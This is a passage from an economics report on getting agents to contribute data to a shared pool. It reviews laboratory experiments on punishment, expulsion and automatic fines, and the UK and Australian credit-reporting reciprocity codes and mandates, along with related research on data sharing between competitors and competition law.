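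Ten periods may be too few for the benefits of punishment to outweigh its costs. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) had fixed groups of three play for 50 periods. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that the gains from teamwork kept growing while the costs of punishment shrank, so both groups and individuals ended up better off. The researchers concluded, as quoted in the magazine Reason, that the costs "become negligible". So the threat goes largely unused in the long run, once a group has paid to establish it.

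### Expulsion by vote

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) is the closest laboratory equivalent to being shut out of a data pool. In the experiment, 128 students played in groups of 16 for 15 periods. Each player received 10 experimental dollars per period, each worth 3.5 US cents, and every dollar contributed paid 0.2 experimental dollars to each member.

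After every period except the last, players saw one another's contributions and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved permanently to a second group, where players received only 5 dollars per period and had no votes. Each player who voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar.

The experiment included the fee so that selfish players would never vote to expel anyone, which would make the threat empty. David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen had shown that selfish players can cooperate until the last round in a subgame perfect equilibrium if expulsion costs the others nothing.

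Among 15 full contributors, a free rider earns 40 dollars in a period instead of 32. If the group then expels the free rider, that person earns about 5 dollars per period afterward, because few people contribute in the second group. Exclusion from the 25-agent data pool has an effect of similar size.

Without expulsion, contributions started at 67% of what players had, fell to 31% by the third period and reached 8% in the last. When the same players then played with expulsion, contributions started at 83% and reached 98% by the twelfth period. Other groups played with expulsion twice. They contributed between 90% and 94% for most of the first game. In the second, they started at 95%, and every remaining member contributed everything in periods ten to thirteen.

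The number of expulsions fell as players gained experience with the rule. Groups that had just played without expulsion removed 4.5 of their 16 members on average. Groups that played with expulsion twice removed an average of 2.25 members the first time and 1.25 the second, even though contributions were higher the second time. Votes that fell short of half also worked as warnings, since players who received them usually contributed more in the next period. Every expelled player had either contributed the least that period or contributed the second least and been expelled along with the lowest contributor. Average earnings, including those of expelled players, were higher in all 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it.

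Expelling someone was irrational for a selfish voter, but the fee was just under one US cent. In most cases the expelled player had contributed something, about 6 experimental dollars on average, so each remaining member gave up 1.20 per period, or about 4 US cents. The experiment shows that people will bear a small cost to shut out a free rider, but it doesn't show that they would bear a large one. The loss from excluding one of the 25 agents from the data pool is also small.

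In the fifteenth period, when nobody could vote any more, contributions collapsed. Free riding had already begun to rise slightly before that, which fits the incentives. A player who expects nobody to contribute in the last period expects to earn 10 dollars in it as a member and 5 if expelled, so expulsion would cost 5 dollars. Free riding in the fourteenth period gains 8, so it is profitable even if expulsion is certain. Cinyabuguma and colleagues think that relying on the threat kept players from learning to trust one another. In other experiments, where players could talk or where high contributors ended up in groups together, cooperation declined much less at the end. Contributions in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups did not collapse either, but those players could still punish after the last contributions.

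How often the group can vote also affects contributions. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could expel others only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version they also voted after the tenth round on whether to punish those who remained, and this second threat raised contributions in the rounds before the vote.

Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, let groups decide whether to have an exclusion rule. Many groups chose one, even when it cost them money, and support for the rule grew over time.

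### A rule that fines only the lowest contributor

In these games, players have reason to doubt the threat of punishment because punishers must pay to carry it out. Andreoni and Gee (2012) removed this doubt in *Gun for hire* by telling players that a computer would carry out the punishment. Players then only had to work out what the rule implied, without considering whether anyone would want to punish them.

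Players in groups of four each had 5 tokens per period. A token kept was worth 3 dollars to its owner, and a token contributed was worth 2 dollars to every member. The computer fined only the lowest contributor, by just enough to leave that player 3 dollars worse off than the second lowest. If contributions were 5, 5, 4 and 2, the player who gave 2 had earned 6 dollars more than the player who gave 4, and so was fined 9 dollars. If all four tied below 5, each was fined 3 dollars, and there was no fine if all four gave 5.

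This small fine makes full contribution the only equilibrium. When everyone else gives 5, a player who gives 4 gains 1 dollar and pays a fine of 6. When everyone gives nothing, each player can escape the 3-dollar fine by giving one token, at a net cost of 1 dollar. At every other level below 5, each player likewise has an incentive to give more to avoid being the lowest. To apply the rule, the computer needs only the two lowest contributions.

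The 192 students in Andreoni and Gee's experiment played ten periods under one set of rules and ten under another, in groups that changed each period. The table shows averages per player per period for students who began with the no-punishment rules. Earnings are after the cost of punishment, and the most a player could earn if everyone contributed was about 41 dollars.

| Rules | Tokens contributed (of 5) | Cost of punishment | Earnings |
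|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 1.56 | none | $23.82 |
| Players punish one another | 4.11 | $5.86 | $30.69 |
| Automatic fine, imposed | 4.57 | $1.06 | $37.28 |
| Automatic fine, bought by the group | 4.74 | $1.57 | $38.12 |
| Automatic fine available but not bought | 0.71 | none | $19.55 |

When a group could buy the rule for 2 dollars in total, it did so 85% of the time and usually paid more than necessary. The last two rows partly reflect who was in the group, because players willing to pay for the rule may have been more willing to contribute anyway. The imposed fine avoids this problem and raised contributions almost as much. When players had both the automatic fine and the power to punish one another, those who had bought the fine largely stopped punishing.

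Theory predicts no fines under this threat, but some players paid them because they took time to reach full contribution or, in a few cases, never did. The fines cost players less than a fifth as much as punishing one another did. An earlier experiment by Toshio Yamagishi also punished the lowest contributor, but players paid into a punishment fund after contributing, and the fine did not depend on how far short the player had fallen. Contributions rose, but the group was better off only when punishment was cheap enough.

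This result supports using a program that automatically takes a data pool member's deposit after a breach, rather than relying on punishments that members must then agree on. It also suggests that members may be willing to pay for such a program, at least if they have first seen the effects of free riding.

### Revenge and the punishment of high contributors

In Fehr and Gächter's game, punished players could not strike back. When Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which they could, earnings fell sharply. Andreoni and Gee report the same result from a similar experiment by Denant-Boemont and colleagues (2007), and describe the cycles of revenge that can follow several rounds of punishment as disastrous. Punishers who expect revenge punish less, which also makes the original threat less credible.

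Players also punish people who contribute a lot. Fehr and Gächter saw a little of this and suggested that the punishers might have made mistakes, wanted to earn more than the others, or been taking revenge on whoever seemed likely to have punished them earlier. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports that such punishment was widespread in public-goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, players punished high contributors as much as low ones, which cancelled the effect of punishment on cooperation. Punishment of high contributors was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. Results from students in Zurich or Rhode Island may therefore be a poor guide to how a consortium that spans several countries would behave.

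The 50-period experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its players could not take revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis compared groups with no punishment, groups with standard punishment, and groups that could retaliate, all in 30-period games. Standard punishment raised earnings in the long run, but they found no reliable gain when players could retaliate.

Other experiments changed the rules to make revenge difficult or to require wider support for punishment. Andreoni and Gee cite an experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues in which players earned more when they could not see who had punished them. In another, by Casari and Luini, a punishment took effect only if at least two members requested it, and the group gained over time. The vote on expulsion requires half the group to agree, and an expelled member can no longer hurt the others. The automatic fine leaves nobody to take revenge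 on. These rules all suit a data pool better than letting members punish one another individually, although a hospital that loses access may still be able to retaliate elsewhere, for instance by refusing to refer patients.

### Fines that should never be paid

A coordinator often needs to know something that the agents know but cannot prove, such as whether one of them altered its records. In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a way to learn such facts. One party reports the fact, the other may challenge the report, and a challenge brings fines so large that nobody should lie or make a false accusation. In equilibrium, nobody challenges the report, so nobody pays a fine.

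Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening tested a version of this with buyers and sellers who both know what a good is worth to the buyer, though a court does not. The seller will spend effort to make the good more valuable only if the price rises with its value, so the price depends on the value the buyer reports. Their *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) gives the rules. If the buyer reports a value of v, the price is 70 + 0.75 × (v − 100). If the seller challenges the report, the buyer pays a fine of 250 and may then buy the good for 5 more than the reported value. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller also pays a fine of 250.

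Suppose the good is worth 260. The table shows what each of them ends up with, leaving out the cost of the seller's effort.

| Buyer's report | What happens next | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 (true) | No challenge | 70 | 190 |
| 240 (false) | No challenge | 85 | 175 |
| 240 (false) | Challenge, buyer accepts the offer of 245 | −235 | 495 |
| 240 (false) | Challenge, buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |
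| 260 (true) | Challenge, buyer refuses the offer of 265 | −250 | −250 |

A buyer that lied does better by accepting the offer, since the good is worth 15 more than it costs. The seller expects this and challenges the lie. A buyer that told the truth would refuse to pay 265 for something worth 260, so the seller has no reason to challenge an honest report. The buyer reasons backwards from this, tells the truth and gets 70.

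In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), an earlier draft of the study, buyers typically reported slightly less than the true value, and sellers often did not challenge these small lies. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused 80% of the offers that followed, and both sides then paid large fines and did not trade. Most pairs opted out of the mechanism when given the choice.

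The refusals look like retaliation. A challenged buyer has already lost the 250, and refusing an offer of 245 loses it only another 15. But the refusal costs the seller 745, the difference between gaining 495 and losing 250. A buyer willing to pay about 2 cents to take a dollar from the seller would therefore refuse. Random mistakes do not explain the pattern, because buyers would then accept offers they should refuse about as readily as they refuse offers they should accept. Two weeks before the experiment, Fehr and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how inclined people were to retaliate, and buyers with a strong inclination told more small lies.

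Sellers were right to expect that buyers would usually reject the offer that follows a challenge. With these payoffs, challenging a report of 240 is worthwhile only if the seller thinks the buyer will accept the offer at least 57% of the time, and buyers accepted about 20% of the time. A seller could still challenge out of anger, but would give up 425 to take 335 from the buyer. The mechanism fails because the threatened punishment, though large, depends on a seller who would lose money by carrying it out.

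Buyers may also misreport because they fear that the seller will wrongly challenge a true report. A buyer who is sure that the seller will challenge even a true report of 260 does better to report 100, pay the fine and buy the good for 105, losing 95 instead of 250. Fehr and colleagues saw this when they reduced the fines to make challenges seem less hostile. Some buyers reported very low values and accepted the fine, only 34.5% of reports were true, and buyers still refused 65% of the offers after small lies. In another version, which gave buyers a larger reward for honesty, some reported too much in the hope of avoiding a challenge. In both versions, pairs kept the mechanism only about 35% of the time.

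Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, also found that players often lied in a mechanism of this type, even when both parties knew the value exactly. Many of the lies came from players who were pessimistic about how the other party would behave. Each step of the backward reasoning may be simple, but a player who doubts that the others will follow it has good reason not to follow it either.

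### Two repairs

Fehr and colleagues use the seller's anger to repair the mechanism. The buyer and seller now report the value at the same time. If their reports differ, the seller immediately pays its fine and then decides whether to challenge. This is meant to seem unfair to an honest seller. A seller that has already paid because the buyer lied is angry and has less to lose by challenging.

With the same fines and prices as before, a seller facing a report of 240 would now need to expect at least a 35% chance that the buyer will accept, down from 57%. Even a seller certain that the buyer will refuse would give up only 175, instead of 425, to take 335 from the buyer. Revenge would then cost the seller 52 cents per dollar taken from the buyer, down from $1.27.

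*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) reports that the new mechanism achieves high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. It also proves that the new mechanism can do worse than the old one at some degrees of vengefulness. The buyer and the seller can then settle on the same false report, because neither wants to start a dispute, in cases where the old mechanism would have led to the truth.

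Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden, Takashi Kunimoto, Yifei Sun and Tom Wilkening (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, also have both parties report at the same time. Their two-stage mechanism requires each party to have less confidence in the other's reasoning, and in theory it still works when the parties are slightly unsure of the facts. In their experiments, most players told the truth, whether or not they knew the value exactly.

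### From money to data

All of these experiments use money, so contributions are easy to verify, whereas an agent that submits 20 records may have invented them. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) come closest to this problem with long public-goods games in which players sometimes see one another's contributions wrongly. When players saw contributions accurately, harsher punishments raised both contributions and earnings. When they sometimes saw them wrongly, ordinary punishment left players worse off than no punishment, even in the long run. Very harsh punishment brought earnings back to about the same level as no punishment, because the gains from cooperation only just covered the cost of punishing. Results in a data pool that cannot verify its records should be more like these than like Fehr and Gächter's.

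Free riding also does less harm in a data pool than in the experiments. In Fehr and Gächter's game, one complete free rider reduces the others' earnings by a quarter, from 32 to 24. In the expulsion game, the reduction is 6%. In the 25-agent data pool, one free rider raises the others' losses by 2%. People may get less angry about so little harm and so be less willing to punish. Or they may be angry that someone did not do their share, however little difference it made. The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the number of tokens a player held back always determined both how unfair the player was and how much harm they did.

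The token games also cannot show whether a threat makes people contribute too much, because in all of them contributing everything is best for the group. In the data pool, a coordinator can use the same threat to demand far more than the efficient amount. Experienced players in the expulsion game gave everything they had, and data agents might respond just as strongly to a badly set threshold.

The laboratory players were students who earned around 25 to 35 dollars, made their own decisions and did not have to justify an expulsion to a board. The steering committee of a data-sharing group may not feel the anger that made these threats credible, though it may care more than a student does about being seen as weak. An expelled hospital might also be able to get its share back from a single friend still in the group, which an expelled player could not do.

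## Credit reporting: lenders who must share data to see it

Credit bureaus have relied on exclusion for decades. A lender that reports its borrowers' records can look up what other lenders have reported, while a lender that reports nothing sees little or nothing. The agents are banks, credit unions and finance companies, and the bureau is the coordinator. A bank already knows which of its customers pay on time, so collecting the data costs it little. But sharing the data can hurt the bank, because a rival that sees the records can pick out its best customers.

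### The same level in and out

Lenders report two kinds of record. Negative records cover defaults, bankruptcies and court judgments. Positive records also cover accounts in good order, with details such as the type of credit, the limit and whether each payment arrived on time.

In the UK, the Steering Committee on Reciprocity (SCOR), a forum of trade associations and bureaus, writes the rules. Under its *Principles of Reciprocity* (2018), a lender gets back only the level of data that it supplies, and it is expected to supply everything it holds at that level. A bank that reports only defaults therefore cannot see other lenders' positive records. Access depends on the kind of data a lender supplies, not the amount, so a credit union that reports all of its ten thousand accounts sees as much as a bank that reports all of its ten million. Small lenders therefore get far more data from the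 pool than they put in, which would not happen under the one-for-one swaps of Hakim and colleagues.

The lenders mostly monitor themselves. Each names a compliance officer, and from time to time SCOR asks each lender's chief executive, through the bureaus, to confirm that the lender complies. The bureaus must write the principles into their contracts with lenders, along with a right to audit. If someone complains, SCOR's chair gives the lender 28 days to respond. The full committee then considers the matter, and the chair writes to the lender's chief executive, who has 14 days to answer. Mediation follows. SCOR has no powers of its own, so it can only ask the bureau to enforce its contract, which it does "as a very last resort". SCOR's secretary reports complaints to the committee but keeps the records confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often a complaint has reached that stage.

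Australian law allowed lenders to exchange only negative records until March 2014. The Australian Retail Credit Association (ARCA), whose members are lenders and bureaus, then wrote a similar code, the Principles of Reciprocity and Data Exchange (PRDE). According to the competition regulator's *Draft Determination* (ACCC, 2020), a lender can receive information only up to the level it is willing to supply, and it must supply the same information to every bureau it has a contract with. An ARCA subsidiary administers the code, and its board has two directors from lenders, two from bureaus and one independent director. Disputes go to a panel of industry peers and then to an independent arbiter called the Eminent Person.

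By June 2020, nobody had convened the panel or appointed an Eminent Person, according to ARCA's *Principles of Reciprocity and Data Exchange (PRDE)* (2020), the association's application to renew the code. The only disputes had come from lenders reporting their own breaches. ARCA calls the enforcement mechanism credible and says it had not been used because the system was new and many lenders had only just finished connecting.

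But according to the same application, the administrator knew that some lenders were withholding repayment histories in certain circumstances and had no formal way to intervene. Bureaus could often have seen these gaps in the data they received, yet none had raised a dispute against a lender. ARCA suggests this may be because they don't want to quarrel with their customers. A bureau that cuts off a bank loses the bank's fees and records, so it has even more reason to relent than a coordinator that only cares about the agents.

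ARCA proposed letting the administrator request information from a suspected offender and open a dispute itself. It also proposed letting the panel or the arbiter rule that a breach was technical and immaterial, with no further consequence. That is sensible, because lenders are more likely to report small breaches if a report doesn't have to lead to a sanction.

### Why a lender would join

Daniel Klein's *Promise Keeping in the Great Society* (1992) explains credit bureaus as a substitute for personal reputation. Merchants in a small town know who pays, but in a large society a customer who cheats one merchant could go to the next unless the merchants share records. A merchant who stays outside the bureau has to lend without seeing those records.

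Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli's *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993) examines when that threat is strong enough to make lenders share. In their model, each lender knows about its local residents but nothing about people who move in. Sharing becomes more attractive as borrowers move more often and differ more in risk, while fear of competition discourages it.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of 1,000 at 10% interest, and one newcomer in ten repays nothing. Ten loans to newcomers earn 900 in interest and lose 1,000, so a lender that cannot tell who will repay turns them all away. With the bureau's records, it lends to the nine who will repay and earns an average of 90 per newcomer, counting the one it rejects.

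Joining would be profitable however few newcomers there were, if nothing else changed. But the lender's existing customers are all reliable, and they pay 10% because no rival knows this. Once the lender reports their records, rivals can make them offers, and it has to cut its rate to keep them. The table shows how many of its potential customers must be newcomers for joining to be profitable.

| Interest rate after sharing | Gain per newcomer | Loss per existing customer | Share of newcomers needed |
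|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 0 | any |
| 9% | 81 | 10 | 11% |
| 8% | 72 | 20 | 22% |
| 6% | 54 | 40 | 43% |

The UK principles work against this fall in rates. Subscribers must never use shared data to target another specific subscriber's customers or to identify new prospects. They also may not use detailed records to aim balance-transfer offers at applicants' accounts with other subscribers. These bans make lenders more willing to contribute, partly at the expense of borrowers, who would have gained from the lower rates.

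### Australia's four largest banks

Australia tested whether exclusion alone would get lenders to share data. The law allowed positive reporting from 2014, and in December 2015 the ACCC authorised the PRDE, under which only lenders that contributed records would see one another's. The table shows what happened next, using ARCA's figures for accounts other than buy-now-pay-later.

| Date | Event | Accounts with positive records |
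|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Four small online lenders are the only contributors | very few |
| November 2017 | Government signals that it will make reporting compulsory for the largest banks | very few |
| February–March 2018 | National Australia Bank (NAB) starts reporting, then HSBC | 9% |
| September 2018 | The other three major banks start | not given |
| June 2019 | | 54% |
| September 2019 | The last major bank finishes | 85% |
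| February 2020 | A bill passes the lower house, then stalls in the Senate | not given |
| June 2020 | | 92% |

For two years, the threat of exclusion from the shared data did not persuade any large bank to report its own. All four started within a year of the government's announcement and finished before any law was in force. A first bill, introduced in 2018, lapsed. It would have required the major banks to report half their accounts by late September 2018 and the rest a year later, which is roughly what they did. The date they started is better evidence that the prospect of a law influenced them than the year between the two stages, because the PRDE also gives a new member twelve months to move from half its accounts to all of them.

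ARCA conceded that the prospect of legislation "galvanised participation". This carries some weight, because ARCA was asking the regulator to renew ARCA's own rules and so had reason to credit them instead. Equifax, the largest bureau, also acknowledged the pressure from government and regulators. Experian, another bureau, stressed that lenders had relied on the PRDE to get their own managers' approval to join.

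Exclusion may still have contributed to the rush. The first major bank to report would give its records to its rivals and receive those of four small firms in return. Once NAB had joined, the other three major banks would miss out on its records if they stayed out. The announcement also weakened the case for holding back, because a bank that expects to have to report soon cannot protect its advantage for long and mainly delays its own access to the pool.

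Smaller lenders provide a cleaner test, because the government intended to compel only the largest banks and their subsidiaries. It expected the others to follow, since they would have to contribute to see the big banks' records. HSBC, Citigroup, Teachers Mutual Bank and the finance company Latitude all started in 2018. Martin reports in *Comprehensive credit reporting lifts approval rates, Arca submission finds* that the number of participating organisations rose from 49 in 2020 to 137 in 2026.

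Lenders were under other pressures to share data too. Regulators expected them to check applicants' debts more thoroughly, and a lender without positive records risked attracting the borrowers that others had turned down. Even so, nearly 40 mutual banks had not started sharing by mid-2020, and the pool contained no buy-now-pay-later accounts.

The lenders that joined after 2020 added little data. ARCA's 2020 figures imply about 24 million accounts with positive records, and Martin reports more than 22 million for 2026. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but nearly all the data evidently came from lenders already reporting in 2020, above all the four major banks, which then supplied almost 70% of the accounts. The threat of a law therefore probably brought in most of the records, although denying data to lenders that didn't share it brought in many lenders.

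Parliament made reporting compulsory in 2021. The corporate regulator administers exemptions from the law and has extended them to October 2031 (ASIC 2026). The government's threat had therefore worked for about three years without a statute behind it, even though one bill had failed and another had stalled. It was easier to believe than a coordinator's threat to withhold data, because compelling a bank to report gives the government the complete credit records it wants, whereas excluding an agent increases the total loss. In Schelling's terms, the announcement was therefore closer to a warning than a threat.

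### When one party already holds most of the data

Jens Prüfer and Paul de Bijl argue in *From Tipping to Trustees* (2026) that voluntary pools fail because firms with a lot of data profit from hoarding it. According to PYMNTS's account of their reasoning, *Economists Say Voluntary Data Sharing Won't Save Competition*, a small lead grows in markets where firms improve their products by learning from customers, because the leader can copy its rivals' innovations more cheaply. The leader gains little from a pool and strengthens its rivals by joining, so it stays out, or joins in name only and submits poor or outdated data. The threat of exclusion does not deter such a firm from withholding its data.

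The 25-agent example gives the same result. Suppose 24 agents hold 20 points each, and the 25th already holds 10,000 that it gathered in the course of its business. The other agents' 480 points would lower its error from 0.0100 to 0.0095. Its 10,000 points would lower each of the others' errors from 0.208 to 0.0095, a gain more than four hundred times as large. Even a very small loss of business to rivals would keep the large agent out.

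Australian lending fits this description less well. The four major banks together held 55% of credit accounts, an average of less than 14% each. A bank can also use its own data in place of other lenders' data to learn what borrowers in general are like, but no amount of it will show what a particular new applicant owes elsewhere. The major banks therefore had more to gain from the pool than the firms that Prüfer and de Bijl describe, but they stayed out until the government intervened. The empty pool and the fear of losing customers probably explain this better than dominance does.

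Prüfer and de Bijl would replace exclusion with legal penalties. Competition authorities would decide who must share, and a separate public agency would run the pool and audit what firms submit. PYMNTS reports that they would require financial institutions with more than 30% of a market to share data on customers' behaviour with authorised competitors. A bank with the average share of the four Australian banks would have been exempt. Their paper builds on an older proposal for compulsory sharing. Graef and Prüfer (2021) had also defended that proposal, in *Governance of data sharing*, as a way to stop markets tipping towards one firm.

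They also reject formulas, such as the Shapley value, that calculate each firm's fair share of the pool. These formulas require an impartial referee and the value of every combination of firms' data, now and in future. This is a fair objection to fine-grained rewards, but it applies less to reciprocity rules like the PRDE, under which a bureau needs to know only what kinds of record a lender supplies.

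### Contracts that leave every rival better off

Some economists and computer scientists are more hopeful about voluntary sharing. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, model firms that compete through the quality of their predictions. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the probability that a customer who visits the firm accepts its offer. More data raises precision, and customers visit more precise firms more often, so a firm that helps a rival become more precise loses some market share.

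They prove that if no firm has all the data, some further exchange leaves at least one firm better off and none worse off. They also design a contract that raises every firm's profit by the same percentage. The largest firm receives everyone's data. Each smaller firm receives just enough to keep the ratio of its precision to the largest firm's unchanged, so relative market shares stay the same and each firm closes more sales. A firm gains nothing by hiding some of its data.

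The size of the gain depends heavily on how unequal the firms are. Suppose one firm holds 10,000 data points and its only rival holds 400. Customers choose between them in proportion to precision, which follows the accuracy formula from the earlier sections with a ceiling of 0.9 and a difficulty of 1.

| Contract | Precision of the large firm | Precision of the small firm | Profit of the large firm | Profit of the small firm |
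|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.8800 | 0.8000 | 0.4610 | 0.3810 |
| Everyone shares everything | 0.8804 | 0.8804 | 0.4402 | 0.4402 |
| Equal percentage gains | 0.8804 | 0.8004 | 0.4612 | 0.3811 |

Full sharing gives the highest total profit, but the large firm would refuse it because its own profit would fall by 4.5%. It would accept the contract with equal gains, under which the small firm receives about 3 of the large firm's 10,000 points and both profits rise by 0.04%. If both firms held 400 points, each would receive all of the other's data and both profits would rise by 3.7%.

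So the theorem also holds for very unequal firms, but the sharing it guarantees can be close to zero, which is roughly what Prüfer and de Bijl predict. Colin-Mourre and colleagues found a compatible result using real data from a hotel recommendation system, where sharing helped most when firms started with similar amounts of data or when the prediction task was hard.

Tsoy and Konstantinov study firms that compete on price or quantity in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023). They too find that harder learning tasks favour collaboration, as do less similar products. Firms can also collaborate without exchanging records. *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (2024) compares contracts under which two firms share their models, their predictions about new cases, or both, and illustrates them with a simulation based on loan data. Each kind of contract is best in some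 settings.

### Banks that report and mislead

A lender can meet its reporting obligation and still keep its advantage by distorting what it reports. Mariassunta Giannetti, José Liberti and Jason Sturgess (2017) found evidence of this in *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation*, using records from Argentina's public credit registry. Banks there had to share their ratings of borrowers with competing banks. Before the ratings became visible, banks lowered those of good borrowers about whom they had favourable private information, making them less attractive to rivals. They also raised the ratings of weak borrowers who had several lenders, so that the other lenders would not rush to withdraw credit.

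A coordinator that counted reports would have seen full contribution. Mechanisms that detect fabricated data by comparing agents' submissions would work poorly here, because they need two agents to have sampled the same thing, and often only one bank knows a borrower well. A mandate can also make the problem worse by bringing in lenders that would rather have stayed out, which is one reason Prüfer and de Bijl want technical audits.

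Payment records are easier to check than ratings, which are opinions. Borrowers know whether they paid, and in Australia they can get basic access to their own records for free. Martin reports that 64% of Australians surveyed had obtained a copy of their credit report, up from 47% in 2020. But a borrower who would complain about a payment wrongly recorded as missed has no reason to complain when a lender fails to report a missed payment.

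### Rivals who need permission to share

Competition law limits what information lenders may pool. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) lists three things firms need to collude: a common understanding, a way to monitor one another and a credible punishment for anyone who deviates. Shared information can help with all three. If banks could see one another's current loan prices, they would quickly notice a rival that undercut them and could retaliate, and the expectation of retaliation could keep prices high. In Green and Porter's model, cartel firms have to infer cheating from the market price, but better data would let them detect it directly.

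The features that make threats against free riders believable therefore also make threats against price-cutters believable, and regulators have to judge which kind of threat a given exchange supports. Borrowers' repayment histories help a lender assess risk without revealing what its rivals plan to charge, and the OECD notes that sharing risk data can support financial stability. However, it warns that even aggregated data can help firms coordinate if they can infer one another's conduct from it. Several jurisdictions now treat an exchange of information as a possible infringement even without proof of a wider cartel.

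An agreement among competitors to refuse data to anyone who doesn't contribute also needs scrutiny, so ARCA asked the ACCC to authorise the PRDE. Authorisation protects the signatories from legal action, and the ACCC can grant it if the public benefits outweigh the harm. The ACCC found that they did, partly because the code helps small lenders compete with large ones. Any lender allowed to take part under the Privacy Act can join on the same terms. The requirement to supply every contracted bureau equally also stops a large bank from favouring one bureau and leaving the others with incomplete records.

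Reciprocity can still harm small lenders that lack the right kind of data to share. The UK government's *CCDS Post Implementation Review 2024* (2024) discusses new banks that offered business loans but no current accounts. If such a bank was willing to report its loan book, it should have been able to see current-account data at a matching level. In practice, it saw only warning flags, such as whether a customer might be overindebted. The rule was meant to deter lenders from withholding data, but it also limited access for lenders that had no current-account data to share.

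The UK is moving away from rules that lenders run for themselves. The FCA, the financial regulator, found in *Credit reporting* that SCOR was ineffective at driving change, representing a range of interests and acting transparently. A new governance body is due to replace it, and the FCA-led proposals summarised in JD Supra's *Credit information* include mandatory reporting. Under a mandate, a lender that stopped reporting would answer to the regulator, which, unlike a credit bureau, doesn't depend on the lender's fees.

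Australia has kept its reciprocity code alongside its mandate because the law covers only the largest banks. The ACCC re-authorised the code until 31 December 2026. MPA's *Credit reporting framework draws broad lender support ahead of review* describes the public consultation that will determine whether the code continues after that.
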